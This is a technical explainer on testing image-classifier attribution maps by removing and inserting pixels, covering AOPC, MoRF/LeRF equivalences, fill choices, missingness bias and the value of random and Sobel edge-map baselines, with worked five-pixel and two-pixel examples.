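# Testing attribution maps by removing and inserting pixels, and the Sobel edge baseline

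## Attribution maps and the problem of checking them

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, gives each pixel of an image a number representing how much that pixel mattered to an image classifier's output. An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into classes such as "cat" or "fire engine". People use these maps to find out why a classifier gave a particular answer. For example, *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) traced a network's mistaken "cow" label to the one black sheep in a photograph of several sheep.

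Dozens of methods compute such maps, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. At least some of those maps must be poor guides to the model, or else they measure different things. To tell good maps from bad, researchers often remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and check whether the classifier's output falls. This test has its own problems, and a simple drawing of the image's edges, made without a classifier, is useful for exposing them.

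A classifier takes in pixel values and computes one number per class, the class score (or logit). A final step called softmax turns the scores $s_k$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

A class's score can change while its probability stays the same. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives cat 5, dog 3 and fox 1, which makes the probability of "cat" about 87%. If someone blanks part of the image and all three scores drop by 2, the cat score falls from 5 to 3 but the probability is still about 87%. Some methods and tests work with the score and others with the probability, so it matters which one a paper reports.

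Suppose a classifier recognises cats by their ears alone. Given a photograph of a cat on a sofa, it outputs "cat" with high probability, and repainting the fur, the tail and the sofa would not change that. The correct attribution map for this photograph is dark except for two small triangles at the ears. Most people would find this map a bad explanation of why the picture shows a cat, even though it correctly explains the classifier's output.

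### The main explanation methods

The simplest explanation method is the gradient, the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. It measures how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of these derivatives in one pass from the output back to the image. Guided Backprop modifies this pass by also setting negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for any negative input.

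A derivative describes only what happens very close to the actual image, and there the output may have gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that could have produced the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a reference image $r$ that stands for the absence of any content, usually a black one, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real image $x$:

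$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt$$

Here $g_i(t)$ is the gradient of $F$, the classifier's output for the class in question, with respect to pixel $i$ at the blended image $r + t(x - r)$, which lies a fraction $t$ of the way along the line. In the example this gives $x$ a score of 1, as it should, and in general the pixel scores add up to $F(x) - F(r)$. But because of the factor in front of the integral, a pixel that equals the reference always scores zero, even if the classifier relies on it. If the cat has pure black ears and the reference image is black, Integrated Gradients leaves the ears dark.

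Three further methods can be applied to any of the methods above. SmoothGrad computes a map for each of several copies of the image with random noise added, then averages the maps. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. The last two are closely related, because the mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean. Both discard the sign, so a pixel that counts strongly against "cat" ranks as high as one that counts strongly for it.

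Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) weights each feature map in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score (before softmax) with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero. On the networks used in the paper, the result is a 14-by-14 grid. Each cell covers a 16-by-16 patch of a 224-by-224-pixel image, so Grad-CAM could show that the top of the cat's head mattered but could not trace the outline of an ear.

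Occlusion and RISE need no gradients. Occlusion slides a blank patch across the image and records how much the output drops at each position. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks, soft-edged patterns that dim some regions and leave others visible. It then averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability the classifier gives the masked image. Pixels that tend to be visible when the probability is high get high scores. Both methods measure the effect of hiding parts of the image, which makes them similar to the removal tests later used to evaluate them.

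### Why there is no answer key

The correct map for the ear classifier is known only because the example specifies it. A real network has millions of learned weights, and nobody can tell by inspecting them which pixels it used. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this difficulty is inherent, because anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it.

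This makes a strange-looking map hard to interpret. If a map for the cat photograph highlights the sofa, the explanation method may have failed, or the classifier may have learned to associate cats with sofas. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that distinguished a faulty method from a faulty model, or either of these from side effects of altering the image. They instead derived their method from axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution should have. Axioms rule out some methods, but several others satisfy many of them and still produce different maps.

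One solution is to test methods in a designed environment where the relevant pixels are known. *AttributionLab* (2023) does this, scoring each method by how well its map matches ground-truth masks of those pixels. Failure there is strong evidence against a method, but success shows only that it works on a designed case. Showing that it works on ordinary networks requires separate evidence, which is presumably why the paper also applies the methods to a standard network trained on photographs.

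*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) explains why human judgment can't replace other ways of checking the maps. It distinguishes *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to a person, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. This distinction has become standard. People can rate plausibility but not faithfulness, because if they understood the model well enough to rate faithfulness, they wouldn't need the explanation.

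Checking whether people perform better with explanations doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, and their performance would improve, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its answer. The worst case in practice may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, such as one that persuades a judge that a risk prediction rests on sensible grounds when it doesn't. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong for some input, and the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

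### Boxes around objects

Many image datasets come with bounding boxes, rectangles that people have drawn around the objects. These are a readily available substitute for known correct attributions. Localisation scores measure how well a map agrees with the box. The pointing game counts a hit if the map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box. Intersection over union (IoU) treats the top-ranked pixels as a region and divides the area it shares with the box by the total area the two cover.

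Suppose the box around the cat contains 12,000 pixels and the ear classifier uses only the 600 that cover the ears. A perfectly faithful map, which marks only the ears, has an IoU of 0.05. A map that fills the box has an IoU of 1, although 95% of the pixels it marks had no effect on the output. The pointing game does no better, since the faithful map and a map that peaks on the tail both get full marks.

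The error is worse when the evidence lies outside the object. A network may detect cows partly by the grass under them, or cars by the road. A faithful map will then mark the grass or the road, and a localisation score will penalise it. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, note that a map can be faithful but badly localised, or well localised but unfaithful. They observed the first case in their own experiments.

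To score localisation, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright region of each Grad-CAM map and got the location wrong for 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for gradient maps on the same network. This is decent evidence that Grad-CAM is the better tool for finding objects with a network that has learned only from image labels, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. A correct map of the ear classifier would produce a box around a single ear, which the same procedure would count as an error. *EvalAttAI* (2023) accordingly classes scores that count the important pixels inside a human-drawn region as measures of plausibility.

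### Removing pixels

A removal test checks an attribution map by measuring how the classifier's output changes as pixels are removed. If the classifier relies on a cat's ears, blanking them out should sharply lower the probability of "cat", while blanking out the same number of pixels on the sofa should hardly change it. So if a map ranks the right pixels first, removing pixels in that order should lower the output quickly. The test can also remove pixels in the opposite order, or start from an empty or blurred image and put pixels back. Versions of this procedure are called MoRF, LeRF, deletion and insertion. Because the test uses no human annotation, a map that marks grass gets full credit if the classifier depends on grass.

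Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the classifier's output may drop simply because the altered image is unnatural, since the classifier never saw cats with missing pixels during training. The test also works best when pixels contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg say all heat-map explanations assume. If the ear classifier needs only one ear, removing the left one doesn't change its output, and a map that correctly ranks the left ear first gets no credit until the right ear is removed too.

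Even without these catches, a removal score means little by itself. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a deletion score of 0.081 for Grad-CAM on 200 images of hand signs, where lower is better. Is that good? The paper supplies a comparison: removing pixels in random order gives 0.211. It concludes that the highlighted region is the evidence the network relies on, and not just a plausible overlay. The comparison can't carry that much weight. Random removal scatters small holes over the whole picture, while Grad-CAM's ranking soon blots out the hand, and any procedure that located the hand might do nearly as well without consulting the network. (The paper has separate evidence that its maps depend on the network: they collapse into a near-uniform field when the learned weights in the later layers give way to random ones.)

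A map made without the model is a useful comparison because it can't contain any information about what the classifier learned, so its removal score must come from the image or from the test itself. A random ranking controls for the damage that removal does to any picture. An edge map, which the Sobel filter computes from local changes in brightness, controls for more, because it follows the outlines of objects and in a cat photograph will usually include the ears. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared the output of an edge detector with the maps of several explanation methods and found them strikingly similar. Hooker and colleagues treat both the random ranking and the Sobel map as a minimum that every explanation method should beat. If a method fails to beat the edge map, its removal score is no evidence that the map reflects the classifier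 rather than just the picture.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

Researchers call these control maps baselines, but they also use the word for other things. Hooker and colleagues use "random baseline" to mean a ranking to compare against, while Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use "baseline" for the rival methods in their experiments. For Sundararajan and colleagues, the baseline is the black image from which Integrated Gradients starts, and other papers extend the term to the grey, black or blurred values that replace removed pixels. A removal test of Integrated Gradients can easily involve all of these, so a sentence such as "the result depends on the baseline" can be read in at least two ways.

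From here on, *baseline* means only a comparison map. The *fill* is the value that replaces a removed pixel, and the *reference image* is the starting point of Integrated Gradients.

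## How removal and insertion curves become a score

To score an attribution map, a removal test sorts the pixels by their values in the map, replaces the top few with a fill such as black, runs the classifier on the altered image and records the output for the original class. It then replaces the next few pixels as well and repeats the measurement. Plotting the outputs against the share of the image removed gives a curve that starts at the classifier's output for the intact image and, if every pixel is replaced, ends at its output for an image of pure fill. The map's score is an average over this curve, or the area above or below it.

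Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set the pattern. They cut each photograph into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and overwrote the patches with random values, starting with the one the map ranked highest. They called this order *most relevant first*, or MoRF, and stopped after 100 patches, when 15.7% of the image was gone. Their score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in output:

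$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removal steps, $L$ is the number of steps, $f$ is the output for the class, and the angle brackets mean an average over all test images. With a good map, the output falls early, so a higher AOPC is better.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) restates the formula so that it also covers the opposite order, *least relevant first* or LeRF. Its sum starts at $k=1$, which makes no difference because the term for $k=0$ is zero. Under LeRF a low AOPC is good, since a good map ranks the pixels that the classifier ignores as least relevant. Those pixels are removed first, so the output should change little for many steps.

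Petsiuk and colleagues kept the MoRF order but removed every pixel and took the area under the curve, with the share of removed pixels on the horizontal axis. In this deletion test, a smaller area is better. Their insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most relevant first, so a larger area is better. With the convolutional network ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, their method, RISE, had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

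Deletion area and AOPC are closely related. If both cover the same steps, the average height of the curve is the output for the intact image minus the AOPC. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) report a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross, which they take to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier completely stops recognizing the bird. That interpretation fits a curve that stays near 1 and then collapses, but not one that falls to 0.27 at once and stays there, which has practically the same area.

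### A five-pixel example

Suppose an image has five pixels, all with value 1, and a classifier computes the score

$$f(x) = 0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.15x_3 + 0.05x_4 + 0\,x_5$$

The intact image scores 1. Removing a pixel sets its value to zero. A correct map ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Suppose an edge map ranks them 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. The table gives the score after each removal.

| Map and order | Intact | 1 gone | 2 gone | 3 gone | 4 gone | 5 gone | AOPC |
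|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, MoRF | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.708 |
| Edge, MoRF | 1 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.567 |
| Correct, LeRF | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.292 |
| Edge, LeRF | 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.433 |

For the correct map under MoRF, the drops are 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95, 1 and 1. They add up to 4.25, and dividing by six gives an AOPC of 0.708. A random order has an expected AOPC of 0.5 in both directions. The edge map does better than random in both directions, but only because it ranks the most important pixel second by chance.

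### Insertion is removal run backwards

Someone who adds the two most relevant pixels to an empty canvas gets the same picture as someone who removes the three least relevant pixels from the full one. Insertion with the most relevant pixels first therefore passes through exactly the same images as LeRF removal, in reverse. In the example, inserting pixels in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 gives scores of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95, 1 and 1, which is the "Correct, LeRF" row read from right to left. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, write the identity as

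$$\mathrm{Ins}_{\mathrm{MoRF}} = \mathrm{Del}_{\mathrm{LeRF}}$$

and note that it holds when every pixel is a step of its own.

Taken literally, their formulas give different scores for insertion and deletion in the example, 0.85 and 0.65, because the insertion average includes the complete image but not the empty one, and the deletion average does the opposite. Joining the points with straight lines and taking the area underneath gives 0.75 for both. As Hama and colleagues point out, every order starts and ends at the same two images, so the treatment of the endpoints can't change which of two maps scores better.

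Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, derive the same identity in the form "insertion area equals one minus deletion area". The wording is easy to misread because their deletion formula removes the lowest-ranked pixels first and measures the output lost. In the usual deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first, the two areas are guaranteed to sum to one only if the pixels contribute independently.

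The identity also holds only if both tests use the same fill. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant fill for deletion and a blurred canvas for insertion, partly because an oval patch of real pixels on a plain canvas can look like a balloon. The only image their two tests share is therefore the intact one.

### Why MoRF and LeRF agree when pixels act independently

The MoRF and LeRF scores in the table add up to 1 for each map. This isn't a coincidence. The five-pixel classifier is additive, meaning that removing pixel $i$ lowers the score by the same amount $w_i$ whichever other pixels are already gone. Let $p_i$ be the pixel's position in the MoRF order and $d$ the number of pixels. Removing one pixel at a time produces $d+1$ images, counting the intact one, and pixel $i$ is missing from $d+1-p_i$ of them. In the LeRF order its position is $d+1-p_i$, so it is missing from $p_i$ images.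 Hence

$$\mathrm{AOPC}_{\mathrm{MoRF}} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_i (d+1-p_i)\,w_i, \qquad \mathrm{AOPC}_{\mathrm{LeRF}} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_i p_i\,w_i$$

and the two add up to $\sum_i w_i$, the difference between the output for the intact image and the output for pure fill. That total is the same for every map. Anyone who knows a map's MoRF score can work out its LeRF score by subtraction, and the two tests must rank all maps alike. In a random order the average position is $(d+1)/2$, so the expected AOPC is half the total, which is where the 0.5 comes from. Hama and colleagues obtain an equivalent formula for additive functions in general.

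The argument assumes that the removal runs to the end. Gevaert and colleagues, like Samek and colleagues, stop at about 15% of the pixels to keep the images from becoming too unlike the classifier's training data. A MoRF test that stops early checks only the top of the ranking, and a LeRF test only the bottom. If the five-pixel test stops after two removals, the orders 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 5, 3, 4 tie under MoRF. Under LeRF, the correct order has lost 0.05 by then and the other 0.2.

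### What interactions do to the scores

Real classifiers are not additive. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) give the example of a face, where hiding just one eye or just the mouth may barely change the output, but hiding them together may change it a lot.

The classifier that needs only one of a cat's ears behaves the same way. Let pixels 1 and 2 of five be the ears, and let the output be 1 if at least one ear is visible and 0 otherwise. A map that ranks the ears first has an AOPC of 0.667 under MoRF and 0.167 under LeRF, which add up to 0.833 rather than 1. If the classifier needs both ears, the same map has 0.833 and 0.333, which add up to 1.167. The sum is therefore below the total when pixels are redundant and above it when they are jointly necessary.

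Hama and colleagues have a formula for interactions from which the size of this gap follows. For a group of pixels $u$, let $\Delta_u$ be the part of the change in output that appears only once all of them are gone, and let $s_u$ be the distance in the ranking between the highest- and the lowest-ranked pixel of the group. Then

$$\mathrm{AOPC}_{\mathrm{MoRF}} + \mathrm{AOPC}_{\mathrm{LeRF}} - \left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(d)})\right] = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_u s_u\,\Delta_u$$

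A single pixel has $s_u = 0$, so only interactions contribute, and they contribute more the further apart a map ranks the pixels involved. The two orders can therefore disagree about which map is better. Suppose a second map finds only one ear and ranks the pixels 1, 3, 4, 5, 2. For the classifier that needs just one ear, this map gets 0.167 under both MoRF and LeRF. The map that found both ears also gets 0.167 under LeRF, but it gets 0.667 under MoRF.

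Damage to the image also appears in the formula as an interaction. If the blanked pixels happen to form a shape that the classifier recognises, the output depends on the pixels as a group rather than on each one separately. A gap between the two orders is good evidence that the pixels don't act independently, but it doesn't show whether the cause is how the classifier processes the image or how the fill changed it.

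*EvalAttAI* ran deletion and insertion with the same fill, the mean of each colour channel, in steps of 5% up to 45% of the pixels, and reports that the two tests gave contradictory results. This would be impossible in an additive model, even when the tests stop at 45%, because removing the top $k$ pixels lowers the output by the same amount that inserting them raises it. But the curves tracked accuracy, the share of images classified correctly, which changes only when an image crosses a threshold. The threshold alone creates interactions between pixels, so the contradiction doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier combined pixels in a complex way.

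Some of the disagreement between deletion and insertion scores is related to how concentrated the map is. Deletion starts from the real image and stays close to it for a while, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary canvas far from it. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied how finely its own explanation method divided 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and found that sharp maps scored better on deletion and spread-out maps scored better on insertion. The paper uses this to explain why RISE does so well on insertion, and treats deletion as the better test because it evaluates the classifier on images closer to the original.

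### Choices that change the score

Even with the order and the fill settled, papers differ on several details, including which output to track. Petsiuk and colleagues track the class probability, while Gevaert and colleagues track the score before softmax. Hama and colleagues show that if the probability is an increasing function of an additive score, as in logistic regression, the best possible order is the same on both scales. But the choice of scale can still change which of two imperfect maps does better. Suppose the probability in the five-pixel example is close to 1 when the score is above 0.6 and close to 0 when it is below that, and a second map ranks pixel 1 first but the others in reverse, giving 1, 5, 4, 3, 2. On the score, the edge map does better than this map under MoRF, 0.567 to 0.542. On the probability it does worse, 0.667 to 0.833, because only the step that crosses the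 threshold counts.

The result also depends on how the program handles signs. It can sort pixels by signed value, which puts those that count against the class last, or by magnitude, as *EvalAttAI* did, which may put them near the front. If the weight of pixel 5 changes from 0 to −0.2, a perfectly correct map has an AOPC of 0.675 when sorted by signed value but only 0.575 when sorted by magnitude, because removing pixel 5 early raises the model's score for the class. Of the four explanation methods that Tomsett and colleagues tested, two produce signed maps and two produce only positive ones, so no single sorting rule treats all four alike.

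Each step may remove a pixel, a square patch or a segment (an irregular region of similar pixels). Removing a single pixel takes away little information, since its neighbours look similar. Gevaert and colleagues therefore also run a version with about 100 segments per image. They observe that a method that finds the few most damaging pixels can do very well on the pixel test and less well on segments. Image size also complicates comparisons, because one pixel covers a larger share of a smaller image. Tomsett and colleagues removed single pixels from 32-by-32 images, where one pixel is 0.1% of the area. This is close to the 0.16% that a 9-by-9 patch covers in a 224-by-224 photograph.

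Larger steps save time but make the curve coarser. Removing the pixels of a 224-by-224 image one by one takes 50,176 classifier runs per curve. Steps of 5% take only twenty runs, but the order within the first 2,500 or so pixels no longer affects the result. Møller and colleagues prove that measuring the curve at randomly chosen points gives the correct area on average, which avoids the need for a fixed grid.

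AOPC averages raw drops, so an image that the classifier recognises with probability 0.9 can contribute three times as much as one at 0.3. Dividing each curve by its starting value gives both images the same weight. This is risky for scores taken before softmax, because the starting value may be close to zero. Hama and colleagues instead subtract the straight line that joins the ends of the curve. In an additive model, this line is the average curve over random pixel orders.

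Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero, which can give large areas of an image exactly the same value. LeRF removes those tied areas first, in whatever order the program uses. Møller and colleagues include a fixed rule for ties in their definition. Results are hard to reproduce exactly when a paper leaves out such a rule.

None of these choices makes the curve depend on the size of the attribution values. Values of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04 produce the same curve as 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, although they imply very different things about the classifier.

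### The combined score

The two orders can be merged into one number by taking the average output under LeRF, subtracting the average output under MoRF and halving the result:

$$\text{combined} = \frac{\mathrm{LeRF} - \mathrm{MoRF}}{2}$$

*Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, the documentation of the pytorch-grad-cam software library for attribution maps, gives this formula and averages it over removal levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. With five pixels, those levels correspond to removing one, two, three and four pixels, and the correct map scores 0.31 and the edge map 0.10. Over the whole curve, including the endpoints, they score 0.208 and 0.067. These are exactly the distances of their MoRF scores from the random score of 0.5, so in the additive case halving the difference puts the result on the same scale as those distances. Symmetric Relevance Gain, a newer metric, is based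 on the same difference.

The combined score's advantage appears when pixels interact. A random order has an expected AOPC of 0.333 on the classifier that needs just one ear and 0.667 on the one that needs both, so nobody can judge a MoRF score without first measuring what a random order achieves on that classifier. The expected combined score of a random order is always zero. Reversing a random ranking gives another random ranking, so LeRF and MoRF have the same expected value and cancel. Hama and colleagues prove the corresponding result for insertion and deletion, with interactions among any number of pixels.

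A constant map, which gives every pixel the same value, also gets a combined score of zero if the program sorts the pixels separately for each test and uses the same tie rule both times. Both tests then remove the same pixels in the same order, so the outputs cancel whatever the picture shows. Tomsett and colleagues mention such a map as an example of a useless explanation that nevertheless satisfies several published axioms. On MoRF alone, the constant map's score depends on the tie rule. In the five-pixel example, the rule "lowest number first" gives it a perfect 0.708. With the same rule, a program that reverses the MoRF list to get the LeRF order would give it a combined score of 0.208, which is also perfect. Breaking ties at random brings the combined score back to zero on average.

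### Protocols in 2026

Current papers mostly keep Petsiuk and colleagues' areas under the curves and vary the details. Møller and colleagues subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, using black fill for deletion and blur for insertion, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. They also train an explanation method, Ra-NEM, to optimise these areas directly. It averages 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. Because Ra-NEM was trained for this score, its high average mainly shows that the training worked, and it came fifth on one of the four classifiers. Better evidence is that, in a separate check, its maps changed almost completely when the classifier's weights were randomised.

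Møller and colleagues also state that the ranking with the best area picks out the best set of pixels at every size only if those sets nest, each containing the one before. Suppose pixel A alone gives an output of 0.4, while B and C each give 0 alone but 1 together. The best single pixel is A and the best pair is B and C, so no ranking can be right at both sizes.

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, use blur for both tests, explain the class that the classifier ranks highest, and report 95% bootstrap intervals, which show how much an average would vary with a different sample of images. Because the areas depend only on the ranking of the pixels, they add a magnitude-sensitive version that also checks whether the sizes of the attribution values match the changes in output. On the network ResNet-18, a version of Integrated Gradients that blurs the image step by step scores higher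 than FRInGe on insertion, 0.563 to 0.492, but FRInGe has the higher mean on the magnitude-sensitive version, 0.597 to 0.577 (the intervals overlap). Martino and Tschiatschek suspect that the blurring method benefits because the test also uses blur.

In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) remove whole bird parts from 200 test images and report how much each curve improves on a random order of the same parts. Their classifier gains 15.7 points on deletion and 16.7 on insertion, while the best gains among rival classifiers are 12.0 and 10.4. Each explanation belongs to a different classifier, so the gains partly reflect how the classifiers respond to missing parts. Their classifier adds up separate contributions from parts and pairs of parts, which is close to the additive case in which removal tests work best.

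Neither the nine methods that Møller and colleagues compare nor the ten rivals of FRInGe include a control map, not even a random one.

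## What replaces a removed pixel, and how that changes the ranking

A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid of numbers, so a removal test has to replace each removed pixel with another value. As Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, a pixel can't be left blank for the network to ignore. Removing a cat's ears from an image therefore means painting something over them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* that black, blurred, mean-coloured and inpainted images each define absence differently. The choice of replacement can change which explanation method ranks first.

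### The fills in use

Ideally, a fill erases what was there and leaves an image that the classifier can handle normally. Black, a very popular choice, can't erase what was already black, so blacking out a black cat's ears changes nothing. It also adds hard-edged dark shapes, which few training photographs contain. Grey, or the mean colour of the dataset, is less extreme in brightness but makes the same hard edges and fails to erase grey objects. Random noise erases objects of almost any colour, but a patch of it looks at least as foreign in a photograph as a black square.

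Other fills are computed from the image itself. The local mean, the average colour of the photograph, blends in better but still hints at the scene, since a picture of the sea gets a bluish fill. Blur preserves much more. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what ImageNet photographs showed after heavily blurring the whole image. Noisy linear imputation replaces each removed pixel with a weighted mean of its neighbours plus a little noise.

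Generative inpainting is the most elaborate replacement method, using a second network to fill the gap with plausible content. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) checks the realism of such images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the features that a standard network extracts from real and altered images, and it is zero if the features' means and covariances match. The inpainting model LaMa scored 6.727. But a low FID is not evidence that the information is gone, because an inpainter given a cat's head without ears will probably paint ears.

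### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues blacked out 16-by-16 patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded how a ResNet-50 classified the results. The model labeled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. When they removed half of each image at random, the predictions for the whole dataset were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. When they removed only a quarter, most new predictions were still barely related to the original ones. They call this distortion *missingness bias*.

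The choice of replacement can make a removal test useless. LIME, an explanation method, blanks random sets of regions in an image and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches from images given to a ResNet in four orders: the network's own LIME ranking, that of a ResNet trained from a different random start, that of a different kind of network, and a random order. All four changed the predictions at about the same rate.

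The other kind of network was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a set of tokens, each labelled with its position. A program can drop tokens from the set, which is the closest available method to real removal. When tokens were dropped, the transformer's own LIME ranking changed its predictions fastest, followed by a second transformer's ranking, while the random and ResNet rankings had little effect. LIME also dropped tokens to compute the transformers' rankings, which may have helped them. But the ResNet's LIME rankings had the same advantage in the ResNet test, where LIME and the test both used masking, and they still did no better than random.

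Changing the replacement colour didn't solve the problem for the ResNet. The dataset mean, one random colour per image and a random colour per pixel all gave results close to those for black. Blurring and removing very large patches each reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

The last finding suggests that the scatter of the holes matters as well as their colour. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) separates the effect of the holes' scatter on the output from the effect of their location. It removes a random selection of the pixels that Grad-CAM ranks highest, so the holes are scattered as in a random map but lie in the region Grad-CAM chose. This is a fairer comparison than removing random pixels across the whole picture, which changes both the location and the scatter.

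The bias can also run towards one particular answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a brain-scan classifier that correctly outputs "tumor" for an intact scan but switches to "healthy" when someone masks irrelevant areas and leaves the tumour visible. They measure the bias by comparing the share of images assigned to each class before masking, $p_c$, with the share afterwards, $q_c$:

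$$D = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a classifier calls half of all scans "tumor" before masking and a tenth afterwards, $D$ is about 0.37. $D$ compares only the totals, so it would be zero for a classifier that mislabelled equal numbers of tumour and healthy scans.

### Rankings that change with the fill

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested how much the fill affects the comparison of explanation methods. They used more than 15 methods to compute maps for a ResNet-50 on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, then ran the deletion test with 11 fills, including black, random and average colours, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels, and fills that scramble the image's spatial frequencies. The deletion ranking changed so much between fills that a researcher could choose one to favour a particular method.

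The insertion ranking was much steadier, but that doesn't necessarily make insertion the better test. Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score accrues on out-of-distribution images. They measured how far an image was from the training data by its distance, in the classifier's internal features, to the nearest training image. Insertion starts from pure fill, so the best-scoring maps are those that bring the image close to the training data in the fewest steps. The ranking may be stable because this task is much the same for every fill.

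For deletion the proportions are reversed, and most of the score comes from images close to the original, but the later images still affect it. Suppose the output stays at 1 until 10% of the pixels are gone and is 0 from then on. All of the area comes from the first 10%, but the score is as low as 0.1 only because the classifier gave zero for every later image. Those images may be very unlike the ones it was trained on, and if that caused the low outputs, it improved the deletion score without adding to the area.

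Symmetric Relevance Gain, the difference between the insertion and deletion scores, was meant to remove the dependence on the fill. Picard and colleagues tried it with 12 explanation methods and 10 fills and found that the ranking of the methods still changed with the fill. They suggest that the metric looked stable in earlier tests because those tests used only mild fills, which remove little information. Deletion was as unstable on a vision transformer as on the ResNet, and insertion was somewhat less stable on the transformer.

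### A two-pixel calculation

The fill can change the ranking even when the classifier is linear, meaning a weighted sum of pixel values. Picard and colleagues state that for linear models, Integrated Gradients, RISE, occlusion and Gradient-Input (which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient) get the best possible deletion score if the fill is zero. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel, they state that plain gradients and SmoothGrad do best.

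For example, the model $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2$ has two input pixels. For an image with $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, the output is 1, of which pixel 1 contributes 0.8 and pixel 2 contributes 0.2. The first four methods therefore rank pixel 1 first. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad depend only on the weights, 1 and 2, so they rank pixel 2 first. The table gives the expected output after one and two removals, with the mean of the two in brackets, and lower values are better.

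| Change to a removed pixel | Pixel 1 first | Pixel 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0.2, 0 (0.1) | 0.8, 0 (0.4) |
| Noise subtracted | 0.5, −0.5 (0) | 0, −0.5 (−0.25) |
| Noise added | 1.5, 2.5 (2) | 2, 2.5 (2.25) |

Setting a pixel to zero removes its contribution, so the pixel that contributes most should go first. Noise with an average of 0.5 shifts the output by half the pixel's weight on average, whatever the pixel's value. Subtracting the noise favours the plain gradient order, with the largest weight first. Adding it raises the output, so the smallest weight should go first. The second proposition is stated for added noise but uses the plain gradient order, so it has the direction wrong. The best order still depends on the pixel values when pixels are set to zero, and only on the weights when noise is used.

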